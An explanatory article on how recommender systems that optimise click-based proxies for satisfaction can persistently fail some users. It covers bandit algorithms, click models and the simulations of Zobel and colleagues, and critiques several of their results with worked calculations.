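# How recommenders that optimise imperfect measures of satisfaction can harm some users over time

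## What does a recommender optimise, and when does that harm a user?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items to show each user, such as films on a streaming site, posts in a social media feed or products in an online shop. The name dates from 1997, when Paul Resnick and Hal Varian edited a special section on these systems for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They described tools that help people find items of interest in large collections, using other users' evaluations or features of the items. According to a blog note from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, the name shaped how people judge the technology because it suggests advice and leaves out influence over what people come to want.

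A recommender cannot observe true satisfaction, meaning how well the items it serves meet what the user wants. It can record engagement, such as clicks, likes, watch time and session length. So its operator picks a measurable proxy for satisfaction and has the system maximise that.

### The loop

Most recommenders serve a list, record how the user responds, update their estimates of what the user likes, and use the new estimates to choose the next list. Some pool the behaviour of many users, while others learn from one person at a time. In *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random*, Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin (2022) use mathematics to study how this cycle can go wrong in the simpler, single-user kind.

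The social network X has published large parts of its code, so its version of the cycle is unusually easy to inspect. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces what the 2025 code does when a user opens the "For You" feed. The code gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. A model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in each of 15 ways, such as liking, replying or reposting. The post's base score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. The system then applies further multipliers and filters, and mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

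The weights strongly affect how posts rank. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists three from the 2023 version: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose the model predicts that one post has a 30% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply. On those two signals, it scores 0.164. A second post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.185 and ranks higher, although the user is three times as likely to like the first. The paper distinguishes predicting a reaction, which is forecasting, from deciding what each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. More data will improve the forecast but cannot settle whether 13.5 was the right weight for a reply.

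These numbers also change. The 2025 code left out the production weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that a release of 13 August 2026 included them, and that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like. The August figures may be out of date, because X's owner had announced changes by 20 October that would make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

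### Learning only from what it shows

A recommender gets no response to an item it never serves. Mathematicians study this as the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. In the problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. A bandit algorithm is a rule for choosing which machine to play next.

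Take an invented service with three categories of film, which serves one film at a time. The user would like 60% of its comedies, 20% of its thrillers and 70% of its documentaries. The service does not have those figures. Assume for the moment that the user clicks on a film exactly when they like it. After ten films the record might look like this:

| Category | Times served | Clicks | Click average | UCB bonus | Average plus bonus |
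|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.54 |
| Thriller | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| Documentary | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

Serving whatever currently looks best is called exploitation. After one unlucky documentary, a system that only exploited would serve this user comedies and never return to documentaries, their favourite category. The documentary average is zero, and the comedy average cannot fall that low because comedies already have four clicks.

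The solution is exploration, which means sometimes serving an option to learn about it. The ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule picks a category at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average so far. If ε is 0.1, the random picks include a documentary about once in every thirty films. The documentary average climbs towards 0.7 and eventually becomes the highest. From then on, the user likes 70% of the films in the 90% of rounds that exploit the best category, and 50%, the average of the three categories, in the 10% that explore, which makes 68% overall.

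Those two percentage points are lost because the recommender never stops exploring, and they amount to 20 fewer liked films in every thousand. Regret is the running total of such losses, measured against always making the best choice. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that under a good rule the number of inferior choices grows only logarithmically with time. An ε that shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* counts the rounds, can achieve this, and Zobel and colleagues use that version in most of their analysis.

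The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, replaces the random draw with a bonus that is larger for categories the system has served less often and so knows less about. In the version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analysed in 2002, the rule adds √(2 ln *n* / *n*ₐ) to each category's click average, where *n* is the number of films served so far and *n*ₐ the number from that category. In the table, documentaries have the highest total, so the system serves one next. If the user ignores that film as well, the documentary total drops to 1.55, and the system serves a thriller because thrillers now have the highest total, at 1.60.

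Real services show lists, so the rule picks the top several categories at once. Zobel and colleagues first checked that this works when the user behaves as the system assumes. They simulated 100 categories and lists of 20, with a user who likes 75% of the items in half the categories and 50% in the rest. The best possible list contains 15 liked items on average, against 12.5 for a random one. Both rules approached 15, but the ε-greedy version needed around 1,000 lists, and many users would stop before then.

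That success depends on a click model, which is an assumption about how liking and the layout of a list produce clicks. Here the assumption is that the probability of a click on an item equals the probability that the user likes it. If that is true, and the recommender keeps showing every category, then by the law of large numbers the average click rate for each category converges to the true rate at which the user likes its items.

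### Where the proxy and satisfaction part

People click on things that disappoint them and reply to things that infuriate them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article on a study of 715 X users, describes people engaging with posts out of anger while the platform counts the engagement as a request for more. Clicks can also fail to capture satisfaction. Zobel and colleagues give the example of a web search in which the summary on the results page already contains the answer, so the user leaves satisfied without clicking.

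An operator can refine the proxy by recording where the mouse hovers or by surveying users, though a survey answer is also a recorded action that stands in for satisfaction. Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, argues that no proxy can be identical to what it represents. Zobel and colleagues call the remaining gap representational incompleteness, meaning that what the system can record about items and behaviour falls short of what matters to the user. For example, a newspaper may file its articles under politics, sport and culture, while a reader chooses by some quality that none of those labels captures.

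Hildebrandt adds a commercial reason for the mismatch. The people who pay for recommendations, often advertisers, want sales, and a proxy that works for them may serve the user badly. Unlike the first problem, which arises even for a company with perfect intentions because it still has to use a proxy, this one might lead a company to reject a better proxy that it could afford. The mathematical models of persistent harm mostly concern well-meaning companies, so their conclusions are harder to dismiss as a complaint about greed.

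According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way of testing recommenders also treats behaviour such as clicking as the ground truth for satisfaction. Such a test cannot detect a gap between the two, because it uses behaviour to measure satisfaction.

### What "without bias" means

Zobel and colleagues claim that a recommender can fail a user even without bias. They use "bias" to mean the faults that the machine-learning literature usually examines: a badly drawn sample, wrong labels, missing data, and categories or groups with too few examples. Their simulated systems have none of these faults. Each learns from one person, starts with no leaning towards any category, and records every click correctly.

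Statisticians use the word "biased" differently. They call an estimate biased if its expected value differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate, so a click average can be badly biased even when every record is accurate. In the example with three film categories, if the user opens nine in ten thrillers to find out what they are but likes only two in ten, the click average for thrillers will approach 0.9. Collecting more clicks will make this estimate more precise but won't reduce its bias. An ε-greedy recommender will end up recommending mostly thrillers, and the user will like about 23% of what they see. The error is in the click model, so checking the sample or the labels won't reveal it.

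Random measurement error can also harm some users more than others. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, models a majority and a minority whose tastes the system measures with error, and finds that even symmetric error makes their welfare more unequal. In an invented example, 90 of 100 users want item A, 10 want item B, and the measurement is right 80% of the time for everyone. It then labels 26 users as wanting B, of whom 8 do and 18 want A. Item A is still the better guess for those 26, so the system serves A to all 100. None of the users who want B get it, even though the sample is representative and the error rate is equal. Repeated independent measurements would eventually identify these users, so the loss lasts only where measurements are few or the same errors recur.

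### Harmed compared with what?

Persistent harm means a loss of true satisfaction that further learning does not remove. Measuring a loss requires a baseline, and writers on recommenders use at least four, so the same feed can be harmful by one baseline but not by another.

The least demanding baseline is a random recommender, which ignores feedback and picks categories at random. In the film example it would satisfy the user 50% of the time. The system that got stuck on comedies beats it with 60%, while the one misled by clicks on thrillers falls far below it. Doing worse than this baseline means that learning did no good, but the comparison depends heavily on how the random system draws. Zobel and colleagues have it pick among categories with equal chances. With 100 categories and 20 places in a list, any given category then appears in one list in five. If the system drew individual films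 from the whole catalogue instead, a category containing one film in a thousand would appear in only about one list in fifty. Drawing by category therefore serves a niche user better, meaning someone who highly values a kind of item that most users do not want, and it makes the learning system look worse by comparison.

A more demanding baseline is a better policy that the operator could run with the information it has. The comedy-bound system fails this test, because the ε-greedy rule would have reached 68%. The baseline has to be feasible because every real system falls short of the perfect chooser used to calculate regret, which has the true rates of liking from the start. X already offers one feasible alternative, the "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the user chose. The study that Stanford HAI describes compared the two feeds for each user, but scored them on fit with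 the user's stated values, not on satisfaction.

Whether a person would be better off not using the service at all is a separate question. Even the best feed an operator could build may take up an evening the user would have enjoyed more elsewhere. But a mediocre feed may be much better than none, and Hildebrandt stresses that people could not find their way through the present volume of information without recommenders. Engagement records provide little evidence for this comparison because they stop when the user leaves.

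The last baseline is the same user at an earlier time, which seems the most natural of the four but is the hardest to interpret. Satisfaction can fall because the recommender got worse, because the user has already seen the best films, or because their life changed. The user's tastes may also have changed. Hildebrandt argues that commercial systems shift preferences towards what is profitable. If she is right, a user could be content when judged by their new tastes but badly served when judged by their old ones, so anyone using this baseline has to decide which tastes count.

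### Whether satisfying preferences is the right standard

All four baselines measure how far people get what they want. In *Like It or Not*, the philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026) dispute that this is a sound basis for judging recommenders. Researchers commonly describe these systems as estimating a user's preferences to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this amounts to a moral justification, with the satisfaction of preferences as the measure of welfare, and call it "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that research in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has since contradicted.

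The objection applies both to inferring preferences from clicks and to assuming that satisfying a preference benefits the user. People click out of habit or haste as well as preference. Satisfying a preference also may not make someone's life better: they may want another hour of videos at midnight and wish at breakfast that they had slept. Neither better engineering nor a vote among users will settle which of those wishes a recommender should serve. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that there is no value-neutral method of ethics, since even a vote requires someone to decide what people vote on.

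Khosrowi and Beck's criticism applies less to the mathematical results on persistent harm than to the measurements. In a model, the modeller fixes the rate at which a user likes each category, and the system fails to serve the user well even by that standard. On a real platform nobody knows this rate, so a researcher who reports that users are better or worse off must choose a proxy for their welfare, and the criticism applies fully to that choice.

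## How can a system that learns from clicks fail one user for good?

Zobel and colleagues consider the same recommender with two kinds of user. The first clicks on films they like, and the recommender learns to serve them almost perfectly. The second clicks on films to find out what they are, and the recommender can end up offering them nothing they want while its own figures indicate complete success.

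### When a click means that the user likes the film

The simulated service sorts its films into *A* categories, labelled 0 to *A* − 1. In each round it picks ℓ categories and serves a list with one film from each. The user likes a film from category *a* with probability μ(*a*). The reward for a list is the sum of μ(*a*) over its categories, which is the expected number of films on it that the user likes.

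The recommender has no access to μ(*a*), so it estimates it from clicks. In the first model, the chance of a click equals μ(*a*). Zobel and colleagues used this model in the simulation described earlier, where the ε-greedy recommender averaged 14.95 out of a possible 15 after 1,000 rounds.

This recommender would also work for a user who likes only one category, as long as their clicks still showed what they liked. That category's average would be 1 and every other category's would be 0, so once exploration had found it, every exploiting round would include it.

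### When the user clicks to find out

The user in the second model likes every film in one category and nothing else, but does not know what the service calls that category. Zobel and colleagues give the example of someone who likes dark, romantic, foreign-language mini-series. The user opens the films in the order listed until they find one they like or run out.

Suppose the liked film is sixth on a list of 20. The system records six clicks, five of them on films the user disliked, and treats the other 14 films as rejected. The best list for this user, with the liked film at the top, gets only one click, and a list with no liked film gets 20, so the system records the most clicks for the list that serves the user worst.

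The recommender still treats each click as a sign of liking. Until it first shows the category the user likes, every category it has served has a click average of 1, the highest possible. The system estimates its reward at 20 per list, but the true reward is zero.

### How long the user waits

An exploring round fills the list with ℓ different categories drawn at random, so it includes the liked one with probability ℓ/*A*. An exploiting round cannot include it yet, because its average is still zero while at least ℓ other categories have an average of 1. If the system explores with a constant probability ε, each round therefore has an εℓ/*A* chance of showing the liked category for the first time. These chances are independent, so the average wait is one divided by that chance, or *A*/(εℓ) rounds.

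With 100 categories, lists of 20 and ε equal to 0.1, the chance is 2% per round and the average wait is 50 rounds. By then the user has opened nearly a thousand films and liked none. About 13% of such users would still be waiting after 100 rounds. A system that never explored would depend entirely on its first list, which has a one in five chance of including the right category if drawn at random.

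Zobel and colleagues also give a formula for exploration that changes over time. If *p*ⱼ is the probability of exploring in round *j*, the expected wait is

Σₖ Πⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ₖ₎ (1 − *p*ⱼℓ/*A*),

where *k* runs over all rounds and each product is the chance that every round before *k* has missed. This sum can be infinite. Take a system that always explores in its first five rounds and afterwards explores with probability 5/*j*. The chance that the user is still waiting after *k* rounds then shrinks only in proportion to 1/*k*, and adding up those chances gives a total that grows without limit. Every user would see the category eventually, but some would wait so long that the average wait has no finite value. Fading exploration of this kind is what keeps regret low when clicks are honest.

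### Why the liked category drops out again

When the liked category finally appears, the user clicks on it, and its average becomes 1, which is correct and never changes. Yet in the second proposition of Zobel and colleagues, the system stops serving the category. This result depends on the system displaying each list in label order and breaking ties for a place in the list in favour of the lower label.

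Suppose the user likes category 90. Any category with a lower label appears above it on the page, so the user opens that film first. When category 90 is absent, the user opens everything. Categories 0 to 89 therefore get a click every time they appear, and their averages are exactly 1. Exploration keeps producing random lists until at least 20 of these categories have appeared. Category 90 also has an average of 1, but the system breaks ties in favour of lower labels, so the other categories take all 20 places.

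The argument requires the system to keep exploring indefinitely. The published proof assumes only that the probability of exploring stays above zero, which is slightly too weak. Zobel and colleagues also apply the result to a schedule in which that probability shrinks by a constant factor each round, but such a system explores only a finite number of times and might stop before 20 lower-labelled categories have appeared. The proposition holds for constant exploration and for the 1/*t* schedule used in their simulations.

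### What the simulations found

In the first run, the user likes category 5. The user clicks on categories 0 to 4 and then on category 5, so the estimated reward settles at 6, while the true reward tends to 1.

The estimate is six times too high, and Zobel and colleagues present this as a serious error. But the learning system does this user little harm beyond the wasted clicks, judged against either of the first two baselines set out earlier, a random recommender or a better feasible policy. The user finds a film they like every time, after opening five they don't, so each list gets a reward of 1. No policy could do better, because a list contains only one film per category. A random recommender would include category 5 in only one list in five, for an average reward of 0.2.

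Such a user might learn to skip the first five films. Zobel and colleagues reply that the averages of categories 0 to 4 would then fall, so category 5 would move up the list, and the user would skip it too. They assume the user learns once and then stops paying attention.

The second run, with category 90, is much worse. The system's estimate goes to 20, the maximum, while the true reward goes to zero. In a typical run the category appears early, and lower-labelled ones gradually replace it. If the system kept exploring 10% of the time, the user would still find a film they liked in 2% of lists, a tenth of the rate with a random recommender. So learning from this user's clicks leaves them worse off than ignoring the clicks would. Zobel and colleagues report the same pattern in both runs when the system uses UCB.

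### How much depends on ties and display order

Labels are arbitrary, yet they determine whether a user ever sees a film they like. Zobel and colleagues note that a random display order would let the liked category surface, but they do not work through other designs. Their click rule is simple enough to calculate how those designs would affect the user who likes category 90. The table gives long-run values, after exploration has faded away.

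| Order on the page | Ties for a place in the list | True reward | System's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By label | Lower label wins | 0 | 20 |
| By label | Random | 0.22 | 20 |
| Random | Either rule | 1 | 10.5 |
| Highest click average first | Random | 1 | 1 |
| *Random recommender* | – | 0.20 | – |

In the second row, categories 0 to 90 all have an average of 1, and the system picks 20 of these 91 at random. The liked category appears in 20/91 of lists, or about 22%, which is almost the same as with a random recommender because the system has learned to exclude only the nine categories with labels above 90. The published pseudocode for the second model also breaks ties at random, as in this row, whereas the proposition breaks them by label. With lists in label order, the pseudocode as written should give 0.22 for category 90, but the reported value is zero.

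The UCB result has a similar problem. If 91 categories all have a perfect average, the bonus in textbook UCB rotates through them, so category 90 should again appear in about 22% of lists. The reported fall to zero therefore probably depends on an implementation detail. For example, the implementation may cap scores at 1, the largest possible probability, which would restore the ties.

Random display order has a much larger effect. When another category is on the list with the liked one, it now has an even chance of appearing below it, where the user ignores it. Eventually every other category is ignored at least once, and its average falls below 1. The liked category keeps its average of 1 and stays on the list for good. The system's estimate is still wrong, at 10.5 clicks per list, because the liked film is on average halfway down.

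The fourth row is closest to common practice, since feeds and search engines usually put the highest-scoring items first. As other categories drop below it in score, the liked one rises to the top of the page, where the user clicks on it and stops. Even the system's estimate is then correct. So the proposition's result, that the user is certain to lose the category, depends on both a wrong click model and a fixed order that few services would use.

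But these recoveries assume that the user never overlooks a liked film. Suppose they miss it one time in twenty, so the liked category's average can't settle above about 0.95. If a miss soon after the category first appears pushes it out of the list, the user opens all 20 remaining films, and the averages of those categories stay close to 1. Later exploration can't bring the liked category back, because 0.95 is now too low. Permanent failure is therefore still possible with ordinary display rules, but it depends on bad luck early on.

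### A user who likes four categories

In the third run, which Zobel and colleagues call more realistic, the user likes 88% of films in category 3, 62% in category 26, 54% in category 45, 92% in category 77, and none in any other category. The user always opens a film from category 3 when they reach it, and 88% of the time they stop there.

By the paper's calculation, the first 20 categories eventually fill the list. The user likes only category 3 among these, so the true reward is 0.88. The system's estimate is 5.92, from a sure click on each of categories 0 to 3 and a 12% chance of a click on each of the other 16. A list with all four liked categories would give the user a 99.8% chance of finding something to watch. The loss of about 12 percentage points is lasting but far smaller than in the run with category 90.

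A random recommender would do worse here by the paper's own numbers, although the paper says it would again do better because it would keep showing categories 26, 45 and 77. It shows each category in a fifth of its lists, so its reward is 0.2 × (0.88 + 0.62 + 0.54 + 0.92) = 0.592, well below the learning system's 0.88. The gap is wider if we count only whether the user finds at least one film they like, at about 48% for the random recommender against 88%. If anything, 0.88 is too low for the learning system. Category 3 can't lose its place, because only three categories have lower labels and the averages of the 16 categories below it fall once it is always on the list. But other categories, including liked ones, would sometimes replace the three with lower labels.

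This result depends on how the categories are numbered. If all four liked categories had labels 20 higher, at least 20 disliked categories would come before the first of them. Under the proposition's rules, those disliked categories would fill the list and the reward would be zero. Two people with identical tastes and habits could therefore get very different service because of how somebody numbered the catalogue.

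### Click models that already describe this user

Zobel and colleagues say the designers had not anticipated the second user's behaviour. The main objection is that designers anticipated it long ago. Web search researchers have spent years modelling people who work down a list, and some of their models fit this user closely.

Clicks depend on where an item appears as well as on what it is. In a position-based model, the chance of a click is the chance that the user looks at that position multiplied by the attractiveness of the item. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, show why adjusting for position alone is not enough. When British users searched for "myspace", 97% clicked on the site's main page if it came first, but only 11% did so if it came second, below the British version. Using data from the lower placements, a position-based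 model predicted a click rate of 21% in first place. Chapelle and Zhang's model, which also accounts for the results above the page, predicted 95%.

The cascade model includes that influence. It assumes that the user reads from the top, clicks on the first attractive item and stops. If *r*ᵢ is the attractiveness of the item in place *i*, the chance of a click there is *r*ᵢ multiplied by (1 − *r*ⱼ) for every place *j* above it. *Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2015) builds bandit algorithms on this assumption. After a click on the fourth item, for example, the algorithms lower their estimates of attractiveness for the first three items, raise the estimate for the fourth and leave the rest unchanged, because the user never looked at them.

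The order of the list affects how fast these algorithms learn. In one test, Kveton and colleagues put the least promising items first, so that users would look at more of the list before stopping. With 16 items and lists of eight, the total regret of their better algorithm over 100,000 rounds fell from 149 to 60. They warn that real users might find such lists annoying.

A cascade model allows only one click per list, so it cannot describe the second user. *CLAX* (2025), a software library for fitting click models, has to assign a tiny default probability to any click after the first, because the model gives it zero probability.

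The dependent click model removes this limit. Katariya, Kveton and colleagues (2016), in *DCM Bandits*, describe a user who clicks on every attractive item they reach and, after each click, either leaves satisfied or reads on. If *w*(*a*) is the attractiveness of item *a* and *v*(*k*) is the chance that a click in place *k* ends the search, the probability that the list satisfies the user is

1 − Πₖ (1 − *v*(*k*) *w*(*a*ₖ)).

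The system records the clicks but not whether the last one satisfied the user. In a test on search logs for 20 frequent queries on the Russian search engine Yandex, one algorithm designed for this setting had at most half the regret of the best alternative tested after 10,000 rounds.

The algorithm would not help the user in the second model, although this description seems to fit them. It treats the films down to the last click as the ones the user looked at, and this user clicks on everything they look at. Every category, liked or disliked, would therefore have an estimated attractiveness of 1. If ties went to the lower label, the user who likes category 90 would get nothing, and if ties were broken at random they would get 0.2, the same as from a random recommender. A random display order would not help either, because the algorithm discards the films below the last click, and those are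 the only ones the user does not click. The algorithm fails because, in the dependent click model, the chance of stopping after a click depends on the film's position, whereas this user stops because of what the film is.

Chapelle and Zhang had already made that distinction in 2009. Their model gives each item one probability of attracting a click and another of satisfying the user who clicks. It also includes a probability that an unsatisfied user carries on to the next item. The second user is a special case of this model, because every item attracts them, only the liked category satisfies them, and they always carry on when unsatisfied. For users who always carry on, Chapelle and Zhang's simple method treats the last click as the satisfying one and counts how often each item receives it.

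Kveton and colleagues tried the same idea in a bandit, with simulated users who follow Chapelle and Zhang's model. Their cascade algorithm counted only the last click as a success. With 16 items and lists of four, regret levelled off within 100,000 rounds in every setting they tried, which suggests that the algorithm had found the best list, though they had no proof that it would.

Counting last clicks would also prevent the failure for the user who likes category 90, even if the system displayed lists and broke ties by label. Whenever category 90 appears, it gets the last click. Another category gets the last click only if it is at the bottom of the list and category 90 is absent. A few categories with high labels could match category 90's score, but far fewer than the 20 needed to push it out. A method published 13 years earlier could therefore have prevented the failure in the second model.

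### Does a better click model solve the problem?

Zobel and colleagues accept that developers can fix a fault like this once they know about it. But they argue that human behaviour is too varied for any click model to cover fully, so the model will always miss some other behaviour. They also argue that the system may be unable to detect when this happens.

Research on click models supports the first part of that reply. Chapelle and Zhang discarded the roughly 3% of search sessions in which people clicked results out of order, because their model didn't allow for them. They also list other behaviour the model leaves out, such as gathering a little information from each of several pages.

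They found another gap by checking what people did after the last click. Some then clicked "next", which suggests that the last result had not satisfied them, although the model counted it as satisfying. Adding these "next" clicks to the model raised its score from 0.748 to 0.765 on a standard measure of ranking quality, where the maximum is 1. The user in the second model does something similar whenever they reach the end of a list without finding anything they like.

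A rule that suits one user can also be wrong for another. Katariya and colleagues compared their algorithm with a version that kept only the last click, using simulated users who follow the dependent click model. The last-click version had higher regret because it threw away useful clicks. But the user who likes category 90 needs the last-click rule. A platform with both kinds of user would have to tell them apart or use a method that works for both.

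Lattimore, Kveton and colleagues (2018) try the second option in *TopRank*. They cite experimental evidence that no single existing click model fits a whole population of users, and they make weaker assumptions that hold in both the position-based and cascade models. Their algorithm shows items in random order and ranks one above another only once it has earned clearly more clicks.

The second user does not satisfy all of those assumptions, but the algorithm should still find their category in the end. When the liked film and another film are both on the list, the liked one never gets fewer clicks. But with 100 categories and 20 places, usually at most one of the two is on the list, and it gets a click just by being there. Only about one informative comparison in eighteen reveals a real difference. A rough calculation from the algorithm's confidence rule suggests that it would need about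 ten thousand lists to start favouring the liked category. Random order therefore protects this user in theory, but few people would stay that long.

Newer interfaces lead to user behaviour that older click models never covered. Streaming services such as Netflix arrange films in carousels, which are rows that the user can swipe sideways. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) analysed the eye movements of 87 people choosing films from screens with ten rows of fifteen. Most click models assume that once someone has looked at an item, its position no longer affects whether they click. Because the rows were in random order, the click rate among people who had looked should then have been about the same in every row, but it varied considerably. People also tended to look straight at the films and ignore the row titles. According to Kang and colleagues, the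 one published click model for carousels wrongly assumes both that position stops mattering once someone has looked and that users read the row titles.

The study cannot show how many users behave like the one in the second model, because the experimenters told participants to click on one film per screen. It does show that researchers had carried over assumptions from web search without checking them, even though carousels had been the standard design in streaming for more than a decade.

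Work on replacements is at an early stage. Kang (2026), in *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation*, is developing a model in which the user compares all the films they have considered and picks one, so a film's appeal depends on its competitors. *Ranking Bandits for Carousel Interfaces with Observable Browsing Depth* (2026) uses a record of how far the user browsed, which earlier bandits generally had to infer from clicks. That record would show which films the user could have seen, but not whether a click meant interest or a search for something better.

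Unmodelled behaviour does not always lead to lasting harm, though, and Zobel and colleagues' argument goes further than their evidence on this point. Kveton and colleagues and Katariya and colleagues both found that their algorithms performed well with users who broke the models' assumptions. Kveton and colleagues suggest that an algorithm can choose a good list without the exact probabilities. If a wrong click model makes every category look twice as attractive as it is, the best ones still rank highest. The second model's user is a harder case because they open everything, which gives disliked categories the same perfect average as the liked one.

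The user who likes category 90 is unusually persistent, reaching the twentieth item on a list every time for as long as the service keeps failing them. A 90% chance of carrying on after each unsatisfying result best fitted Chapelle and Zhang's search data. At that rate, only about 14% of people would reach the twentieth item.

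## What happens when the system has no category for what the user wants?

In the third model of Zobel and colleagues, the user clicks on the films they want and no others, so their clicks no longer mislead the recommender. They want films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia, but the service sorts its films by genre, such as drama, comedy or thriller, and does not record the country. The films they want are therefore scattered through every genre. Zobel and colleagues call such an unrecorded kind of film a hidden category.

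### How learning uses up the wanted films

The recommender gives each genre a weight and fills the 20 places on a list by drawing genres at random in proportion to their weights. Within a genre it picks films at random. When the user clicks on a film, the service removes it from the genre and adds a new one. If θₜ(*a*) is the weight of genre *a* in round *t*, *f*ₜ(*a*) is the share of its films that the user wants, and *C*ₜ(*a*) is the number of clicks it gets, then

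θₜ₊₁(*a*) = θₜ(*a*) + *C*ₜ(*a*)

*f*ₜ₊₁(*a*) = *f*ₜ(*a*) − *k* *C*ₜ(*a*).

The first equation describes how the system learns, with each click adding one to the genre's weight. The second describes how the share of films the user wants in the genre's stock changes. Each click removes a wanted film, and the user may not want its replacement, so the share falls by *k* on average. If a genre holds 50 films and the user wants half of all new films, *k* is 0.01.

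A click makes the recommender serve a genre more often, but it also leaves fewer films in that genre worth serving. Zobel and colleagues compare the recommender to a predator and the wanted films to its prey. The comparison is incomplete because predators starve when prey runs short and the prey can then recover, whereas nothing in this model ever lowers a weight.

Suppose all 100 genres start with a weight of 0.5, the user wants half the films in each, and the first list contains ten wanted films from ten different genres. Those genres now have a weight of 1.5, so on average they fill a quarter of the next list, but the user now wants only 49% of the films in them. The second list will contain 9.95 wanted films on average, compared with 9.98 if all genres were drawn equally. Further clicks widen this small difference.

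The two equations also imply something that Zobel and colleagues do not point out. Every click adds one to a weight and takes *k* off the matching share, so if all genres start equal, then in every round

*f*ₜ(*a*) = *f*₀ − *k*(θₜ(*a*) − θ₀).

The genre with the highest weight always has the fewest wanted films left, so the recommender ranks the genres in exactly the reverse of the correct order. A weight based on the recent click rate, instead of total clicks, would fall as the wanted films ran out.

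### What the simulations found

Zobel and colleagues simulated 100 genres and lists of 20, with an initial share of 0.5 in every genre. Over 100 runs, the learning system collected fewer wanted films on average than a random recommender. A version using UCB, a rule that favours options with less data, gave similar results. Eventually, both the learning system and the random recommender offered almost nothing the user wanted, because the user had used up the supply.

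In a second version, the user gives every film a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the service replaces all 20 films after each list, so the wanted films no longer run out. Zobel and colleagues prove that under a random recommender each genre's share *x* approximately follows the equation d*x*/d*t* = *f*₀ − *x*, so it drifts back to its starting value *f*₀ whenever chance moves it away.

The learning system still did slightly worse than the random one in this version. It was sometimes ahead, but never for long, and the UCB version did about as well as the random one. Zobel and colleagues explain that a genre with few wanted films gets few clicks, so its weight falls behind those of other genres. Meanwhile the service is replacing the genre's unwanted films, so the genre improves just as the recommender starts to recommend it less.

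### How much the supply of films decides

These results depend heavily on the assumptions about supply, as a calculation not in the paper shows. In the first version, each click lowers a genre's share by 0.01 from a starting value of 0.5, so each genre can provide 50 clicks and the whole catalogue 5,000. Both recommenders keep serving every genre at least occasionally, so both eventually reach that total, and the user gets the same number of wanted films from either. The random recommender gets halfway in about 350 lists, and the learning system takes longer.

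The second version constrains the outcome even more, because every possible rule averages ten wanted films per list in the long run, including one that knows which country each film comes from. A new film replaces each one served, and the user has a 50% chance of wanting it, so ten wanted films arrive per list on average. Over time, a recommender can't serve more wanted films than arrive, and it can't serve fewer because the unserved ones would fill up the catalogue.

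With 50 films in each genre, that better-informed system could at first serve 20 wanted films per list. It would use up the initial stock after about 250 lists and then drop to ten per list, like the others. A real service may not have this limit, because it adds films whether or not this user has seen the old ones.

Compared with a random recommender, the loss in the first version is a delay, and the loss per list in the second shrinks towards zero. Neither is a persistent harm by that baseline, but in the second version learning never brings any improvement.

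### Genres with nothing to teach

That lack of improvement comes from another simplification. Zobel and colleagues give every genre the same share of wanted films. Even a recommender that knew these shares perfectly would have no reason to prefer one genre to another, so before any films run out, every set of weights does equally well. Doing no better than random is therefore almost an assumption of the model, and depletion then makes the recommender do slightly worse than random.

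The shares would be exactly equal only if the user's taste had no statistical connection with any genre. In practice, some genres would probably contain more Spanish, Mexican and Colombian films than others. The recommender could benefit from this by learning which genres contain more of these films, without having to discover the hidden category.

Suppose there are two genres, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the films never run out. The weights start at 0.5 each, and the recommender follows the same rule as before. The first list of 20 contains ten films from each genre, which bring eight and two clicks on average. The weights become 8.5 and 2.5, so the better genre gets 77% of the places on the next list. If every later list also brings the average number of clicks, the numbers change as follows.

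| List | Places for the better genre | Share of films the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 77% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.75 |
| Long run | 100% | 0.80 |
| *Random recommender* | 50% | 0.50 |

The weaker genre's weight keeps growing, but only in proportion to the fourth root of the other genre's weight, so its part of the list shrinks towards zero. The learning system tends to 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the random system. Replacing all the films after each list would not change this, as long as the new films in each genre kept the same shares.

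The missing category still harms the user in this example. Genre weights can never get the user above 0.8, whereas a system that recorded each film's country could fill the whole list with films the user wants, if it had enough of them.

The damage could also be much greater than in the paper's simulations, where the user wants half of the catalogue. If the user wanted only 2% of the films in every genre, a random list of 20 would contain 0.4 wanted films on average, and two lists in three would contain none. Learning about genres would not help this user, but recording each film's country would. This loss shows up only when the system is compared with a better policy that the operator could run, not when it is compared with a random recommender.

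### Learning the category from other people

The recommender in this model learns from one person, so it can use only the categories that somebody has given it. Collaborative filtering uses the behaviour of many people to predict what one of them will like, so it can connect films without a named category for what they have in common. Suppose a few thousand subscribers watch mostly Spanish and Latin American films. Their viewing connects a Mexican comedy with a Colombian thriller, although the two belong to different genres. When a new user clicks on both, the system can offer other films that those subscribers watched.

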